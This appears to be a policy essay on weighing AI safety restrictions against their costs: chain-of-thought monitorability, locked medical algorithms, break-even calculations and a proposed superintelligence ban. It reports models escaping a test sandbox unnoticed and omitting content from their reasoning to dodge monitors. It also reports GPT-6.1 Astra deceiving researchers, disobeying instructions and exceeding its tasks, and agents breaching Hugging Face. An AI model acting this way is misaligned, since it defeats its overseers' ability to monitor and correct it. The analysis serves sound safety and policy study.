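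OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring a model's reasoning worked much better in almost every setting than monitoring only its actions and final answers. Outsiders often cannot read that reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that several Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default.

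### Why the text may not match the computation

A model may settle on an answer before it has finished writing its reasons. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's internal state can indicate whether its answer will be correct before the relevant reasoning appears. Researchers can then stop the model early with little or no loss of accuracy, so in those cases the remaining text was not producing the answer.

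A model might also leave things out of its reasoning on purpose. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, researchers asked models to follow wording rules, such as reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 2.7 percent of the time in its reasoning and 61.9 percent of the time in its final answers. OpenAI considered the low figure good news, because a model that cannot control its reasoning text probably cannot use it to mislead a monitor.

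*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that monitoring depends on and asks developers to publish an indicator for each. Two of them are that the model must need written text for complex reasoning and that the text must be readable. Monitoring is unreliable if any condition fails, so a high readability score is not enough if the model can do the dangerous part of its reasoning without writing.

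### What readable reasoning costs

OpenAI compared large models that reason briefly with smaller ones that reason for longer. A smaller model could be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it needed more computing for each answer. OpenAI calls this extra computing a monitorability tax. For example, if the smaller model needs a quarter of the computing for each word but writes eight times as many words, it uses twice as much computing, and users wait longer.

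Developers also have to give up some kinds of training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises them in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train reasoning to "look nice" if they can avoid it. Such training could teach a model to hide bad intentions instead of abandoning them. Developers who follow the advice have to tolerate messy or embarrassing reasoning.

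Training may recover some lost readability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. Monitoring improved in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less useful. The reward does not involve a monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. This kind of reward can restore information that a model could easily write down, but it does not make the model need to write out its reasoning to produce the output.

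### What reasoning in hidden states would gain

A word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits of information. The model's internal state at that point is a list of thousands of numbers. If it has 4,096 numbers and each carries two useful bits, the state holds about 8,200 bits, nearly 500 times as much. A method called Coconut feeds this state straight back into the model instead of first turning it into a word. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that such a hidden "thought" can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas text commits the model to one.

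Hidden reasoning has beaten written reasoning on tasks that involve exploring many options or backtracking from dead ends. But the likely gain is smaller than the bit count suggests. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that the extra capacity may hold noise or misleading patterns. *The Weight of Silence* argues that, at least in chess, the training that changes a model's weights accounts for more of the improvement than the hidden thoughts do.

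The commercial gain is easier to see. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", which passes the internal state through the same layers more than once before the model writes a word. Running 50 layers twice gives 100 layers of computation without storing more weights. Hashim explains that this gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model but leaves less for a monitor to read.

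OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report but replied that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model that could do little reasoning without writing it out. When Hashim asked for more detail, the company referred back to Pachocki's post. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had helped write the 2025 warning about fragile monitoring, which asked developers to report such changes. To measure the capability lost by keeping reasoning in text, OpenAI would have to train a looped model and an ordinary one with the same amount of computing, then publish their performance and how often monitors catch each one misbehaving.

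### The measurements of late 2026

Depth is a poor guide to what a model can do silently, meaning without writing any working. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes tests of several frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 2 December. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra silently solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra's silent ability has grown much faster than its depth.

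Architecture is only one reason models can do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability also grows because models get better at predicting text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence and asks every leading laboratory to publish the relationship for its own models. If the relationship holds, a developer cannot keep reasoning visible just by avoiding certain designs, because ordinary progress will gradually hide it. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

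Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* suggests comparing what a model can do without writing out its reasoning with its total ability. A model that takes on week-long projects, but can silently do only work that would take a student 40 minutes, still has to write down most of its planning. Even so, that much unseen work may be enough to plan one harmful action.

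AISI also tested a monitor that sees only a model's actions. It told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. Even that version refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so watching actions still helps. Overseers may come to depend on it, though it is a weak substitute for reading the model's reasoning.

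The evidence on deliberate omission has also become less reassuring. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

### Locked medical algorithms

Regulators can also restrict later changes to a model without restricting its design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device*, that the AI devices it had authorised typically used "locked" algorithms, which always give the same answer to the same input and do not learn from patient data during use. A significant change to the algorithm could require a new review, much as the Darlington freeze required one for any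 change to the shutdown software.

The capability lost by locking a device appears only after it enters service. A hospital could measure this loss by running an updated copy alongside the locked device on new patients. Suppose the locked device at first finds 90 of every 100 cases of an eye disease, but only 84 after clinics buy different cameras. If a retrained version would find 91, the locked device misses seven more cases in every 100 than the retrained one would. A fair comparison would also count the bad updates that the lock prevented.

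In December 2022, Congress authorised the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, and the agency issued final guidance on AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For the eye device, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new cameras and release the update without another application if the new version passes a stated test. Similarly, but on a smaller scale, Darlington's redesigned software had constants that engineers could adjust within a proven range.

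The scheme recovers only the improvements that the manufacturer foresaw. It also relies on the test in the plan for much of the assurance that a fresh review would have provided, and the test becomes less reliable as the manufacturer repeats it. If a worthless update has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck and the manufacturer tests 20 such updates, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require new patient data for each one.

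## Decide whether a restriction is worth its cost

A hospital that uses a locked medical algorithm gives up later improvements to protect itself against bad updates. A restriction like this is worth keeping as long as the extra harm regulators expect from an unverified system is greater than the benefit people lose by going without it, including any safety the system would have added.

### A worked example with invented numbers

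Suppose a plant needs its protection system once every ten years, and a failure then would cause $100 billion of harm. The old system fails once in 1,000 demands, so its expected harm is 0.1 × 0.001 × $100 billion, or $10 million a year. If the replacement is sound, it fails once in 10,000 demands, and its expected harm is $1 million a year. If it has a hidden flaw, it fails once in 10 demands, and its expected harm is $1 billion a year.

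If p is the chance of a flaw, the new system's expected harm in millions of dollars a year is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 1,000.

| Chance of a flaw | New system | Old system | Effect of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $51 million | $10 million | Adopting adds $41 million a year |
| 0.9 percent | $10 million | $10 million | None |
| 0.5 percent | $6 million | $10 million | Refusing adds $4 million a year |

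The regulator should refuse the new system if it has a 5 percent chance of a flaw, even though it is very probably ten times safer than the old one. A sound replacement saves $9 million a year, while a flawed one costs an extra $990 million, so the switch is worthwhile only if the new system is at least 110 times as likely to be sound as flawed. With a 5 percent chance of a flaw, it is only 19 times as likely.

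Two competent engineers could easily disagree about whether the chance is 5 percent or 0.5 percent, and neither could prove the other wrong. With a break-even figure, they only have to decide whether the chance is above or below 0.9 percent. Other benefits change the break-even figure. If the new system also saved $4 million a year in upkeep, the direct saving projected for Limerick, it would rise to 1.3 percent.

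### When it pays to verify first

If a flaw makes a system fail on one demand in ten, 50 random tests have a 99.5 percent chance of exposing it. A regulator who still sees a 5 percent chance of such a flaw after the system passes those tests must doubt that the tests were realistic, so she needs a different kind of evidence.

Suppose an inspection could show for certain whether the new system has the flaw. The plant would adopt the system if it were sound, which has a 95 percent chance, and keep the old one otherwise. Expected harm would fall from $10 million to about $1.5 million a year. That saves roughly $170 million over 20 years before discounting, so the inspection could be worthwhile even if it cost $100 million.

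An imperfect inspection is worth nothing if its result can't change the decision. If an inspection catches four flaws in five and never rejects a sound system, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 5 percent to just over 1 percent. That is still above break-even, so the regulator would refuse the system whatever the inspectors found. In this example, an inspection can change the decision only if it catches more than about 83 percent of flaws. One that catches 95 percent would lower the chance to about 0.3 percent, well below break-even.

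### What a backup changes

Now suppose the regulator still sees a 5 percent chance of a flaw but adds a backup that fails once in 100 demands. If the two systems fail independently, expected harm falls from $51 million to about $0.5 million a year, against $10 million for the old system alone. The result depends on how often whatever disables the new system also disables the backup:

| Share of the new system's failures that also disable the backup | Expected harm a year |
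|---|---|
| None | $0.5 million |
| 1 percent | $1.0 million |
| 10 percent | $5.6 million |
| 19 percent | $10 million |
| All | $51 million |

The new system with a backup is therefore safer than the old system alone unless the two share about a fifth of their failures.

That comparison makes the new system look slightly too good, because the plant could add the backup to the old one instead. Expected harm would then be $0.1 million a year, still lower than with the new system. But the backup cuts the difference in expected harm between the two systems from $41 million to $0.4 million a year, so a saving of $4 million in upkeep would now outweigh it. With a good backup, the regulator can approve a system she still has doubts about, because being wrong would cost about a hundredth as much.

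### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

An expected harm of $51 million a year averages two very different possibilities, $1 million and $1 billion. A wealthy country might accept that average if it could repair the damage. But the average is a poor guide if the damage would be permanent, because nobody could later recover the loss.

Making a choice that is hard to reverse also means giving up the chance to learn more first. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". Suppose the chance of a flaw is 0.5 percent, so the simple rule favours adopting the new system, and an inspection will settle the matter in a year. If the plant can switch back, it should adopt now, because keeping the old system for that year would cost an extra $4 million. If installing the new system means dismantling the old one, the plant should wait. Waiting still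 costs $4 million, but it removes a small chance of being stuck with a flawed system, and avoiding that risk is worth about $99 million over the next 20 years.

In this calculation, waiting has no value if nobody carries out the inspection, so a regulator who delays a system should know who will inspect it and what they need to find out. *Radical Optionality* describes governments as at risk of acting too early, with little information, or too late, when the chance to govern may have passed. It recommends building regulatory capacity now, whatever one thinks of the risks. This is sound advice where the capacity costs little compared with what is at stake in the decision it might improve.

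### Who pays, and who will not wait

The rule adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the people who gain are rarely the ones at risk. Suppose the utility saves $4 million a year in upkeep and would pay only a tenth of the damage from an accident. The utility then breaks even at a 4.9 percent chance of a flaw, while society breaks even at 1.3 percent. If the true chance is 3 percent, the utility will want a system that makes everyone else worse off. Full liability would remove the difference, but few companies could pay $100 billion.

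Competition is a larger problem in AI than in nuclear power, since a reactor cannot move to another country to escape its regulator. Suppose two AI laboratories each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing an accident that harms everyone. If a restriction makes one stop, the combined chance falls from about 2 percent to 1 percent. If the other then hurries and its chance rises to 1.5 percent, the restriction reduces the risk by only half as much, though the first laboratory has given up just as much.

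OpenAI has made a version of this argument. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, despite the competitive disadvantage. It wants all leading developers to show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed thresholds, but it has not said exactly what those thresholds should be. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with staff in September, but that agreement with rivals might be difficult. Concern about rivals is a good reason to seek a common rule, but a weaker reason for any one company to carry on, because no company would stop if they all acted on it.

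Lobbying affects estimates of what a restriction costs. The companies that pay for the restriction tend to supply them, as the owner did at Limerick and the trade body did in the American dispute over backups. Their figures may be right, since they know the equipment best, but the people who bear the risk seldom have the money to produce their own. A large developer may also support a rule because smaller rivals could not afford to comply with it. A regulator can partly correct for both problems by publishing the estimates and paying someone with no stake in the result to check them.

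### Acemoglu and Lensman's model of gradual adoption

So far the choice has been whether to adopt a system. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly a whole economy should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new one will cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the new technology has become.

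A sector should switch when its extra output now is greater than

The expected loss per year is (chance that a disaster is coming) × (yearly rate at which it would arrive) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (lifetime loss if stuck).

Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so more sectors should switch. To illustrate this, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance of disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the new technology would be stuck, with damage of one to five times their output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and people discount the future at 4 percent. With those values, their formula gives these shares of the economy that should be using the new technology:

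| Years since the technology appeared | Remaining chance of disaster | New technology grows 2.6 percent a year | New technology grows 3.8 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| 30 | 5 percent | 29 percent | 14 percent |
| 40 | 3 percent | 78 percent | 30 percent |
| 50 | 2 percent | 100 percent | 58 percent |
| 60 | 1 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

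Full adoption takes about 40 years when growth is slower and almost 60 when it is faster. The more capable technology spreads more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage when it goes wrong, and when future output grows almost as fast as people discount it, most of the benefit lies far ahead, so a few years' delay loses little of it. This result applies only where the damage would exceed the technology's output. Where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

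Private firms switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would prefer to tax each sector according to the harm it could do to others. If that is impractical, they suggest banning the technology until a set date in the sectors where it could do most harm and allowing it in the rest. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it has little in common with the British nuclear workshops of the same name. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports that the Trump administration tried another kind of staged access when it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to customers approved one by one.

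The 40 and 60 years should not be taken as forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 percent chance of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. They cite the economist Chad Jones, who showed that the answer to such questions can change greatly with people's aversion to risk, which Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves out, and with the form the damage takes.

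Two other assumptions matter more for a safety regulator. The first is that the old technology never causes a disaster, so the model overstates the case for delay wherever the older system is dangerous. If the old shutdown system in the invented example were harmless, there would be no safety reason to replace it. The second is that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread. That is plausible for disinformation, but the faults in the sequencers at Turkey Point went unnoticed for about three years. If people learn mainly from use, slow adoption slows the learning, and a few early trials may be better than a general delay. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that possibility to later work.

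The model has only one economy, so it doesn't cover rivals. Its results on the order of adoption are more robust than its dates. They support using the technology first where mistakes do little harm and keeping it out of the most dangerous uses for longest.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

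The fault was closely tied to the improvement. Gangwar writes that the model was expected to be a major advance over GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A more persistent agent will finish more work, but it may also keep trying when a rule stands in its way.

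Customers went without GPT-6.1's improvements over the model they already had until something better came out. That wait was a matter of weeks, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). As for the risk, OpenAI's researchers had already seen the model misbehave, whereas the regulator in the invented example only suspected a flaw. OpenAI could also reverse its decision at any time, but it could not undo whatever a released agent had done to customers' systems.

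A critic could reply that OpenAI had options between releasing the model and withholding it, such as offering it to a few customers, limiting the programs it could reach, or watching it closely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent, which many customers might have accepted for a much better agent. Withholding a model also does nothing about the danger inside the laboratory, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still under evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, does treat internal risk and release risk as separate problems, with different controls for research, internal use and public release.

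Monitoring might not have worked as a substitute here, because a model that tries to deceive its researchers may also deceive its monitor. The decision to wait looks right on the evidence, mainly because waiting had few drawbacks.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the better model is harder for an outsider to check. Suppose the model would have been worth $150 million to customers over the delay, would have carried out 100 million tasks, and would have caused $1,000 of damage with each unauthorised action. Shelving it would have been worthwhile if it took more than 1.5 extra unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks. An outsider would need OpenAI's measured rates for both models to repeat this calculation with real numbers. The same rates for GPT-6.2 would show whether the later model had improved or OpenAI had changed its standard. OpenAI made this judgment itself, as Anthropic did with its roadmap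 goal, so commercial interests could influence its next decision even if they did not influence this one.

### The proposed US ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. After the pause, developers would submit plans before starting work and obtain approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

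The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" characteristic, defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the capacity to automate AI research, deceive humans, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Penalties of up to 20 years in prison would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

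The case for the bill is that if a superintelligent system escaped control, there might be no older system to return to and no independent backup strong enough to stop it. Waiting for proof of danger could mean waiting until nobody could act, so the sponsors want to ban precursors as well as the finished system. They also have grounds to doubt that companies would notice the danger in time. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover July's breach by its own agents. The same release says that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay development if their technology outran their safeguards. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer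 who support the bill.

Opponents point first to AI's benefits. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, expects more capable AI to speed up medicine and science and lower household costs, and calls many of the worst risks speculative. It also argues that China would not stop, so the United States would lose its lead without removing the danger. Casar says that some people in the technology industry have objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The objection serves their interests, but it is also serious. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the pause would not depend on reaching them.

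Whether the ban is worthwhile depends heavily on what other countries do. As a rough calculation, suppose the ban costs $500 billion a year in lost benefits, and the catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, very roughly a decade of the world's output. If the ban removed the whole risk, it would be worthwhile at any chance of catastrophe above 0.05 percent a year. If developers abroad carried on and the ban removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 0.5 percent a year. The survey median that Acemoglu and Lensman cite is about 10 percent, or about 0.5 percent a year if spread over 20 years. An expert who accepted that median could therefore easily support the ban with an international agreement but be undecided without one. Putting a price on human extinction is questionable, and anyone who counts the loss of future generations will accept a much lower threshold.

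The definition of a precursor is the weakest part of the bill. As Reason points out, the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Read literally, the bill would ban systems already in use, including some that researchers use to write proofs, describe neurons and look for misbehaviour in other models. Losing those tools would slow the verification work that a pause is supposed to allow. Nuclear regulators ask for less evidence when a failure would matter less, whereas a ban triggered by a single trait would treat a slight ability to deceive like a large one.

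The pause is easier to defend than the permanent ban, because it would end when the new department had rules and a way to review models. But it has no deadline, and a government that disliked AI or regulation could leave the department unfinished. The ban has no condition for ending it. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes an earlier call by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a prohibition that would be lifted once there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be built safely, along with strong public support. That is better than no condition, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as consensus.

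Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass Congress. By November, Casar was calling for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. A narrower bill would give up less capability, but its drafters would still have to specify how much automation to allow. The current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

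### Questions to ask, in order

A regulator, a company or a legislature could work through the same list. The order matters because an early answer can remove the need for later questions that take more work to answer.

1. **What will people use if the new system has to wait, and how often does it fail?** Without an answer, refusing looks free.
2. **How much harm could the new system do, and could anyone undo it?** If the harm is small and easy to reverse, approve the system and watch it.
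3. **What chance of a serious flaw would make approval and refusal equally costly?** Work this out before arguing about the actual chance.
4. **Does the evidence put the chance clearly on one side of that figure?** If it does, and the choice is easy to reverse, decide now.
5. **Could a backup, a limiter or a narrower use reduce the harm?** Find out what it shares with the main system before giving it any credit.
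6. **Could an inspection or a trial change the decision?** If no possible result would, do not pay for it or wait for it.
7. **Who gains, who bears the risk, and who supplied the estimates?** Ask too whether somebody else will deploy a similar system anyway, and whether a shared rule could prevent that.
8. **What result will lift the restriction?** Write this exit condition down at the start. For the invented shutdown system, it could be a clean inspection by a team that had already found at least 95 percent of the flaws planted to test it.
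9. **When will the decision come up for review?** Set a date even if no new evidence about the new system seems likely, because the old one is ageing. If its failure rate rose from one in 1,000 to one in 200, its expected harm would reach $50 million a year, about the same as the new system's at a 5 percent chance of a flaw. Decide in advance what happens if the date passes without a decision. Where the harm would be limited, the restriction should lapse unless someone renews it. Where it could be catastrophic and permanent, the restriction should stay until someone lifts it, and whoever keeps it should have to publish the reasons.
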